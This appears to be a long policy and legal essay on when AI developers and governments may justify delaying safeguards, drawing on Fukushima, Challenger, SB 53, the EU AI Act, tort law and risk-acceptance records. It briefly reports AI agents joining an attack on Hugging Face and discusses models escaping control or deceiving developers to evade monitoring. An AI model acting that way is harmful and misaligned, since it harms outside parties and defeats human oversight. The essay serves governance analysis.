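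Hansen and Tickner also excluded alarms that governments never acted on, such as the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer or that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That made sense in a study of excessive regulation, but an estimate of how often waiting turns out well has to include these cases, because officials received a warning, declined to act on it and were right.

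This selection problem affects every attempt to learn from disasters. Suppose that officials receive 1,000 warnings and 20 come true. Inquiries into those 20 disasters will find a neglected warning each time, and readers may conclude that warnings are usually right, though only 2% were. *Hindsight bias*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that the American authorities probably had minor warnings of an al-Qaeda plot before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but probably also had minor warnings about many things that never happened. Effective caution is therefore expensive, because it means attending to all the warnings.

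On the figures used earlier for AI measures, even a warning with a 2% chance of being right would justify outside audits, but not a postponed release. Studying only disasters exaggerates how often warnings come true, which makes expensive precautions look better than they are. The cheapest precautions are worth taking even after correcting for this.

### Which facts moved the judges

The courts in the Fukushima cases agreed on almost everything except the credibility of the warning, which mattered most. The judges of 2025 did not consider an official forecast enough when its own makers had graded it C and other experts disagreed. The *Challenger* commission required much less. It did not expect Boisjoly to have quantified the danger, because NASA normally required proof that a launch was safe. How strong a warning had to be therefore depended largely on who had to prove what before the decision.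 A leader who quietly reverses that burden, as NASA's managers did, can make a sound warning look weak.

Leaders were judged more harshly when an intermediate step was available, whether they had done nothing or done everything at once. Muto and his colleagues lost in 2022 because TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight during the study. They won in the criminal courts partly because the only measure left to consider was a shutdown. Hallett criticised British ministers for neglecting milder restrictions, and Neustadt and Fineberg criticised American officials for passing over a stockpile.

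None of these verdicts condemned a leader merely for asking for a study. The problem arose when the danger continued during the study and nothing forced a decision. NASA flew six times under waivers while its engineers studied the joint, and TEPCO ran its reactors for more than two and a half years while it waited for the civil engineers. Kusano's point about inspections matters here because the 13-month limit would have given the wait an end date that TEPCO could not move.

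The commission and Kusano both put great weight on who knew. Reinartz and the TEPCO directors each kept a warning from people with the power to stop the activity. This failure is perhaps the easiest to judge fairly afterwards, because passing on a warning takes almost no effort and a leader can do it without deciding whether the warning is right. If internal safety warnings at OpenAI were dismissed, as reported, that would raise the same question about who else should have heard them.

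### How far the cases resemble AI

The greatest difference is that forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no past examples to count. The Japanese forecast of 20% within 30 years came from three earthquakes in about 400 years, and the High Court thought that was too little evidence. Flu experts in 1976 had a handful of pandemics, from which they inferred cycles that did not exist. A court that followed the Japanese judges of 2025 might excuse almost any leader for the first AI catastrophe, on the ground that no accepted method had shown it to be a realistic possibility.

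But TEPCO's directors could say that the forecast had never convinced them, and the courts believed them. Dario Amodei could hardly say this about AI after writing that "the risks are clearly here". Even so, a general warning might not be enough. The Japanese courts asked about a wave higher than 10 metres at one plant, not whether the directors knew that tsunamis were dangerous. The closest equivalent in AI is a finding about a particular model in a company's internal risk report.

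The evidence about AI risk more closely resembles the evidence before the *Challenger* launch. Thiokol's engineers had records from earlier flights, but none as cold as the one they were worried about, and Lund told the commission that they "just don't know how much further we can go". An AI company that trains a more capable model is also going beyond what its records cover. But AI companies have less to go on, because the engineers understood how rubber stiffens in the cold, whereas nobody understands as well how a model's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable.

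Once Covid was spreading, epidemiologists could estimate how many deaths another week's delay would cause, even if they disagreed about the total. Nobody can make such an estimate for a month's delay in passing an AI law, because the harm may come suddenly or never.

An AI company can also argue that a rival would go ahead if it waited. TEPCO lacked that excuse, because no rival would have started up the Fukushima reactors if TEPCO had shut them down. But TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity, which helped persuade the judges to require strong evidence for a shutdown. AI companies have no comparable duty to release a new model by a certain date, so a court would have less reason to require such strong evidence before expecting them to wait.

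## What does the law require of AI developers and governments that delay?

Justice Kusano thought that TEPCO's directors should at least have told the regulator how high a tsunami might be. California, New York and Illinois now similarly require AI companies to disclose what they know about catastrophic AI risk. The European Union also requires them to reduce that risk. Elsewhere, a developer that delays a safeguard mainly risks being sued after someone is harmed. A government that delays regulation faces less legal risk, because courts can rarely order officials to act unless a statute already requires it.

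### Disclosure in California

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Because training keeps getting more efficient, a dangerous model could be built with fewer operations than the threshold. A state department must therefore recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

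SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder or theft if a person did it. These thresholds are much lower than the million deaths or $100 billion that counted as catastrophic in the Delphi study.

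Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it would reduce the danger. Before it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is illegal unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

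SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety. A developer could write a lax framework, follow it and describe it truthfully without breaking the law. A developer that promised a pause in its framework would have to keep that promise, but it could rewrite the framework at any time if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. So the law doesn't prevent a change like the one Anthropic made to its voluntary policy in February, though it makes such a change harder to hide.

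Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the "large" category, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Within six weeks, a watchdog group made the first public accusation, saying that OpenAI had released a coding model in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

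Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger. The break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of this rule. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack, yet a state official said at an August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, KQED reported. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators, and the state could not have demanded them under SB 53.

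The gap comes from the definition of an incident. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count under certain conditions even if nobody is hurt, but every other category requires actual harm. Legislators added this restriction by amendment, according to the Assembly's analysis. It was a poor choice, because near misses are some of the best evidence legislators could get. SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack, since it counted incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

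In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma because it makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. They also think California must do more to ensure that the government hears about serious incidents. Otherwise, legislators who are waiting for evidence from SB 53 to guide their next steps may get little of it until people have died.

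### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and in March 2026 she signed a version that mostly follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act uses California's thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either.

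The RAISE Act is stricter in some respects. The bill text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. Large developers may not develop or operate their most powerful models in New York unless they file a statement naming the company's owners and contacts, but the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day. Victims cannot sue under the act.

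The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have done more to reduce risk than the amended act does. It would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The amended act has no such ban.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first American law to require AI developers to undergo a yearly audit by an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law, but the duty doesn't begin until January 2028 (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will have grown about thirtyfold between the governor's signature and that date.

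The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure but a less convincing reason to stop there, since a general ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, wouldn't go out of date when the technology changed.

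Even these state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A draft federal bill, not yet formally introduced, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

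California's legislators introduced much tougher bills on 7 December. One, SB 27, could limit the computing power companies use for AI research and delay the use of new models in that research. Mowshowitz (2026) supports it in *RTFB*, although he writes that he would not have endorsed a similar bill a year ago, because he would have worried too much that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. Another, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

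### Risk reduction in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes rules for justifying the risk they accept.

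These duties began on 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. For the first year, the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Its AI Office gained full powers to investigate and enforce on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

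Europe has delayed only part of its AI Act. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI built into products such as medical devices and toys has until August 2028, but the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, Cooley notes. The delay had little to do with catastrophic AI risk, and it was defensible because it had an end date and companies could hardly prove that they met unfinished standards.

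| Law | In force | Must the developer reduce risk? | Largest penalty | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Only as its own framework promises | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | Only as its own framework promises | $1 million, then $3 million | No, though developers must file a statement to operate |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Yes | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, on the European market |

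The European power to stop a model covers only the supply of models in Europe, so a developer could withdraw a model there and still sell it elsewhere or use it in its own research. The US government has no statute written for stopping a model, but in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. None of these measures clearly lets officials halt a training run, which is what Amodei's proposed brake would do.

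### Negligence and the Hand formula

SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, and its opening findings state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". If an AI model caused a disaster in America, many victims would sue for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their loss.

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault. Under his test, an owner who omits a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Hand concluded that the owner should have kept somebody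 aboard during working hours.

Hand's barge was in a crowded wartime harbour, where people had a fair idea of how often boats came adrift, but nobody has similar experience of AI catastrophes. Suppose that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage and that a safeguard would certainly prevent it. The developer should be willing to spend up to $10 million on the safeguard if the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and up to $10 billion if the chance is 1 in 100. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much about a particular model, so the formula gives little guidance on safeguards that cost between those two amounts.

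It does settle some cases. A safeguard that costs $5 million and removes the whole risk is worth buying at any probability in that range. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, the developer should still buy it unless the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 20,000.

A claim about delay is harder to win because the developer can say it was going to install the safeguard anyway, so only the chance of disaster during the delay counts. The chief executive who postponed a monitor for four months did so to avoid interrupting training for three weeks. If the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster was 1 in 100, the chance over those four months was about 1 in 300, and the delay exposed other people to an expected loss of more than $3 billion. If the yearly chance was 1 in 100,000, the expected loss was about $3 million, probably less than the interruption would have cost.

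He couldn't defend himself just by showing that his rivals had no monitor either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had heard the forecast on working radios. Few tugs had such radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution, so what other companies do is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive.

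Public warnings by executives would help victims prove that the harm was foreseeable. American courts generally admit what a company's chief executive says about its business as evidence against the company. If a swarm of Anthropic's agents did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage in 2027, the company could hardly argue that the damage was unforeseeable, because Amodei had predicted such an event. Victims could also use his warning against other developers, who would struggle to explain why they had ignored it.

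Besides showing that the harm was foreseeable, the victims would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer had omitted and prove that it would have prevented the harm. The Fukushima prosecutors failed partly because they could not prove this last point. A general warning about extinction would help victims less than an internal test that had shown the same fault in the same model. If a criminal had misused the model, the developer could argue that the criminal was responsible. Many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could rule out claims for much of the damage from a cyberattack. Victims who won could collect only what the company and its insurers were able to pay.

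### What directors owe

Shareholders can sue directors who fail to supervise a company. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, this duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors are liable if they set up no such system or consciously ignore the problems it reveals.

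Caremark claims are very hard to win, and the judge in the original case called the theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, so a foolish or careless decision isn't enough. Judges dismiss most of these cases before shareholders can question a witness.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received several warnings about contamination, but board minutes showed no sign that the directors had heard about them. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The case later settled for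 $60 million.

Boeing's shareholders used the same argument after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge found they had adequately alleged that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle.

Model safety is surely as critical to an AI company as food safety is to Blue Bell. A board that never discussed it, or that ignored an auditor's warning under the White House accord, would risk liability. But a board that read the warning, discussed it and decided to carry on would probably not be liable, even if the decision was bad. Delaware's courts distinguish failing to supervise from taking a business risk, and in 2009 they rejected a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market.

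Caremark claims also succeed more easily when a company has broken a law, which is easy to do in the food and aircraft industries. SB 53 gives the boards of AI companies some legal compliance to oversee, though most of it concerns paperwork. The bigger limitation is that the claim belongs to the company, so the company receives any damages and the public has no right to sue. Caremark therefore gives directors a strong reason to have a reporting system but a much weaker reason to act on the reports.

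### When can a court make a regulator decide?

In 1999 a group of organisations asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused in 2003. It claimed that it lacked the power to regulate them, and that doing so would be unwise anyway because the science was uncertain, the government had voluntary programmes and the president might want to negotiate with developing countries.

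In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the EPA, which had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate any air pollutant from cars that it judged to endanger public health or welfare, so its reasons for refusing had to concern whether greenhouse gases did so. The court therefore rejected the EPA's appeals to voluntary programmes and foreign negotiations. Some remaining doubt about the science was not enough either, because uncertainty was a valid reason only if it was "so profound" that the agency could not make a reasoned judgement, and the agency had to say so.

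This is a sensible standard for anyone who cites uncertainty as a reason to wait, and several reasons American leaders gave in 2026 would fail it. Johnson's hope for voluntary safeguards and Trump's concern about China closely resemble the reasons the Court rejected. But *Massachusetts v. EPA* doesn't apply to them, because Congress has passed no law that tells an agency to regulate AI models it finds dangerous. Without such a law, a court can't order an agency to decide whether a model is dangerous.

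Courts use a different test to judge whether an agency with a duty to decide has taken too long. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set it out in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), usually called *TRAC*. Judges consider whether the agency's timetable is reasonable and whether Congress set a deadline. They tolerate less delay when human health is at stake than when only money is. They also weigh the harm from the delay against the other work the agency would have to put aside, and they can find a delay unreasonable even if nobody acted in bad faith.

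Courts have used *TRAC* to make some agencies act. In 2009 the EPA agreed to a request to reconsider its limits on lead in household dust, but eight years later it still hadn't proposed new ones. A federal appeals court then gave it 90 days to propose them. For AI, a court order that came after eight years would be much too late.

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court also limited such claims to specific actions that the law requires an agency to take, so nobody can use *TRAC* to demand a general improvement in AI safety. *TRAC* doesn't apply to Congress or the president either, so no judge can order the House to vote on an audit bill. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Court held that the Constitution generally gives people no right to government protection from private violence, even in the case of a boy whose father beat him after social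 workers had received repeated reports of abuse.

American law sets a fairly demanding standard for officials who delay carrying out a statute, but almost none for legislators who never pass one. If Congress wants to prevent future delay, it could require a regulator to decide by a fixed date whether each new model is acceptably safe, and a court could then enforce that deadline.

### Does international law already require regulation?

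In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it could cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment to public health and other fields. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that governments must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient.

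Druzin and colleagues also draw on the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people as well as not to kill them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has interpreted this as a duty to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies. A government can break the duty even if nobody dies. On this view, a country with AI developers must assess the danger and pass laws to control it, to protect people abroad as well as its own citizens.

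Two climate rulings support parts of this argument. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), an association of older Swiss women complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court ruled for them by 16 votes to one, mainly because Switzerland had not properly set limits on its total emissions and had missed its earlier targets. It did not accept Switzerland's small share of the world's emissions as an excuse. The women had to show only that reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that better policies would have prevented it. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a government could not excuse delay by saying that one country can't make the world safe by itself.

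The International Court of Justice held in a July 2025 advisory opinion that every country must use its best efforts to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that this duty includes precaution. It also held that a government can break international law by failing to regulate private companies. If the same rule covers AI, a government that leaves its developers unregulated could be responsible for the harm they do in other countries.

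The same rule probably doesn't cover AI. Both courts relied on a scientific consensus about climate change, which governments had accepted in reports and treaties. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that no such consensus exists about extinction from AI. The European court also based its ruling on the right to private and family life and didn't decide whether Switzerland had violated the right to life. The International Court of Justice described a duty to protect the environment, which doesn't obviously cover an AI-designed virus or a cyberattack on hospitals. An older rule may fit better. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the same court held that a country must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

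Druzin and colleagues cite other rulings that count against their argument. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had clearly recognised precaution as a general principle of law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to hold that precaution shifts the burden of proof to whoever creates the risk. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate risk" to particular people before a government must protect them.

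One case they cite, *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), supports their argument less than it appears to. The Human Rights Committee considered the danger that rising seas would make islands in the Torres Strait uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. It found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. A government would find it harder to make this argument about AI if it accepted Amodei's forecast of a disaster within a year, though it would probably dispute the forecast.

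Even if the duty exists, it may not require much. Courts usually let governments choose how to protect people, and Druzin and colleagues don't specify what an AI law should contain. California's disclosure rules or Europe's systemic-risk rules might satisfy the duty. Druzin and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harm, but concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support.

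The most practical objection is that a legal duty would be hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinions, including the one on climate, are not binding, and two months after the *KlimaSeniorinnen* ruling, Swiss legislators voted to declare that their country had already done enough. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, would be even harder to hold to account. Neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States doesn't allow individuals to complain about it to the Human Rights Committee, and China never ratified the treaty that the committee monitors. A legal duty could still give diplomats and campaigners a useful argument, but nobody could take either government to an international court for putting off an AI law unless that government agreed.

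## How should a decision not to act be recorded and justified?

Few laws require decision-makers to explain why they are delaying a safeguard. Without a written explanation, outsiders have to reconstruct the decision from emails and memories, as the Japanese courts did with Sakae Muto's choice to ask for another study of the tsunami forecast.

Risk acceptance is a named person's recorded decision to proceed although a stated risk remains. The record is most useful before anything goes wrong. Someone who must sign a statement that a safeguard will wait has to take responsibility for the delay instead of letting it happen by default, and colleagues, directors and regulators can test the reasons while the decision can still change. The record also protects a leader who chose well but was unlucky, because it preserves what she knew at the time.

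### Reasonable practicability

The British rule for rejecting a safeguard comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when the side of an unsupported underground road collapsed. The law required mine owners to make such roads secure unless that was not reasonably practicable. The board argued that it could not afford to prop up every road in every mine. But only some roads needed props, and the board had not shown that supporting this one would have been too much trouble.

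Lord Justice Asquith explained that a mine owner must weigh the risk of an accident, before it happens, against the "money, time or trouble" of averting it. The owner may omit the precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Since 1974, British law has also made employers prove that a precaution they left out was not reasonably practicable.

This is stricter than Judge Hand's formula, under which the victim has to prove negligence and a precaution is required only if it costs no more than the harm it is expected to prevent. The Health and Safety Executive sets no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, but its guidance mentions factors of 2 to 10 from the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In the earlier example, a safety measure prevented an expected loss of 80. Under Hand's formula, a company should pay up to 80 for it. With a factor of 3, a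 British employer would have to pay up to 240.

The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of risk it uses. A coal board could inspect a road to see whether it was crumbling, but an AI company can justify almost any postponement by choosing a low enough probability. The company should therefore record the whole range of estimates and who made them.

### Who may accept a risk

The US Defense Department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), links the size of a risk to the rank of the person who may accept it. Engineers identify each hazard and rate its severity and probability. They try to design the hazard out, and if they can't, they add safety devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. Someone of sufficient rank must then accept the remaining risk before people or equipment are exposed to it.

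An accident that could kill someone or cause at least $10 million of damage counts as catastrophic. On the standard's example scale, the risk of such an accident is "high" if its probability over the life of the item is at least 1 in 1,000. Under Defense Department policy, a programme manager may accept a medium or low risk and a programme executive officer may accept a serious one, but only the military service's top acquisition official may accept a high risk. A representative of the system's users must also agree before an official accepts a serious or high risk.

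An AI company could easily copy this ladder, but the representative would be harder to copy because the people at risk from an AI catastrophe are mostly not the company's users, and nobody represents them. The ladder also gives managers a reason to make optimistic estimates. If a manager lowers the estimate for a catastrophic accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the risk drops from high to serious and a less senior official can sign. Someone other than the person who wants to proceed should therefore check the estimate.

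### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator examines it.

In a safety case, the writer starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several kinds of argument an AI developer could use. The developer might show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm.

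A developer that postpones a safeguard could write a safety case for operating without it until a given date. If the developer can't make that case, it has a strong reason not to postpone. But even a good safety case doesn't explain why the developer rejected a safer option. To explain that, the developer needs something like the British comparison of risk and cost.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

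Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the rules for these reports. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

Anthropic promises to publish a report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models, and any internal models with significantly greater risks, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must describe how these models might contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose any safety goals it missed and notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous report.

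At Anthropic, staff draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They send their decision, the report and the colleagues' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if a comparison with rivals' models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The need for their approval therefore depends on the kind of argument used, whereas the American military standard decides who must sign by the size of the risk.

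Anthropic may redact material for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but it has to disclose each redaction, and at least 200 employees see the full text. It must obtain an outside review only if a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are too heavy for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. It had not done so for the August report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

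Williams and Freund welcomed the reports because no other leading AI company explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way, but they objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. The policy also doesn't require the company, when it decides to wait, to list the safeguards it considered and put off, to publish dissent, or to say when its justification expires.

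Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, rated the risk in each of four categories as low or very low. Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The chapter on sabotage by AI models runs to 45 pages and the description of the benefits of Anthropic's work to four, but the section that weighs those benefits against the risks fits on a single page (p. 91). That section contains the decision to carry on, so it deserved more space.

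METR (2026) reviewed the chapter on automated research, using some material that Anthropic had not published. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. A reviewer who checked only whether the rating was right would have missed how poorly the report supported it.

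In its second report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It later linked the change to its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In the same report, it also admitted a serious lapse. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging.

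Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this. But in February it had listed the filters among its protections and rated the risk of known chemical and biological weapons as very low. By then, the filters had been off for those contractors for about nine months. A record of safeguards should include a test showing that they are running.

Ratings such as "low" can also cover a wide range of probabilities. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from new biological weapons ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The highest estimate is ten times the Health and Safety Executive's limit for an accident that kills 50 people, and the lowest is a fortieth of that limit, although the catastrophe would be worse than Covid-19. Only part of the risk would come from AI, but a reader can't tell from the word "low" which end of the range the company has accepted.

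### Other AI frameworks

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is firmer. A developer that signs it must define in advance what level of each systemic risk it will accept, usually in terms of what the model can do. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has dealt with that risk.

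The developer also sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable, how the developer made the decision, and whether outsiders contributed. The report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions are close to triggers because the developer has to reconsider when one occurs. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report at least every six months.

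The table compares these rules with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Framework | Main record | Who decides | If a safeguard is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and trust | May proceed with an explanation, but must delay some highly capable models if it has a clear lead or its rivals are safer |
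| EU code | Report to the AI Office | The developer | May not proceed if the risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Must hold back a model with "high" capability, but may relax this if a rival releases a similar model without safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Safety case for a model that reaches a critical level | An internal governance body | Must hold back release until that body finds the case adequate |

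All four call for reasons why it is acceptable to go ahead with a model, but not directly for reasons why a particular safeguard should wait. A company whose overall risk is "acceptable" can therefore put off a cheap improvement indefinitely without explaining why, which the British rule would not allow.

### A specimen record

Suppose a fictional developer, Fenwick AI, runs agents on its research computers. It has built a monitor that can block agents from breaking into outside systems. The monitor works, but it also stops 6% of legitimate jobs, and sorting those out would delay research by about three weeks. Fenwick decides to wait 60 days before turning on the blocking.

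| Entry | What Fenwick writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | From 1 March to 30 April 2027, the monitor will send alerts but will not block agents. |
| Risk | An agent breaks into outside systems and does about $10 billion of damage. |
| Chance in 60 days, with no added protection | Best estimate 1 in 1,000. Staff estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. |
| Options rejected | Block now: costs $30 million, removes 80% of the risk. Suspend agent research: costs $90 million, removes all of it. Wait with no added protection: costs $5 million, removes none. |
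| Option chosen | Limit the agents now and block in 60 days: costs $7 million, removes half of the risk until then. |
| Interim protection | Agents can reach only an approved list of outside systems. Someone is on duty at all hours to answer the monitor's alerts. |
| What we expect to learn | By 21 March, an outside team will try to get agents past the limits and will give its own estimate of the risk. By 15 April, engineers will cut false alarms to 1%. |
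| Who bears the risk | Owners and users of outside systems, who have not agreed to it. Fenwick keeps the money saved. |
| Dissent | The head of security testing puts the chance at 1 in 200 and would block now. |
| Triggers | Blocking starts within 24 hours if an agent reaches an unapproved system, if the limits fail for more than an hour, or if the outside team puts the chance above 1 in 400. |
| Owner | The chief executive, by name. The board's safety committee agreed, and the regulator received a copy on 1 March. |
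| Expiry | At noon on 30 April, blocking starts automatically. Only the board's committee can renew the delay, in a new record that counts the exposure from 1 March. |

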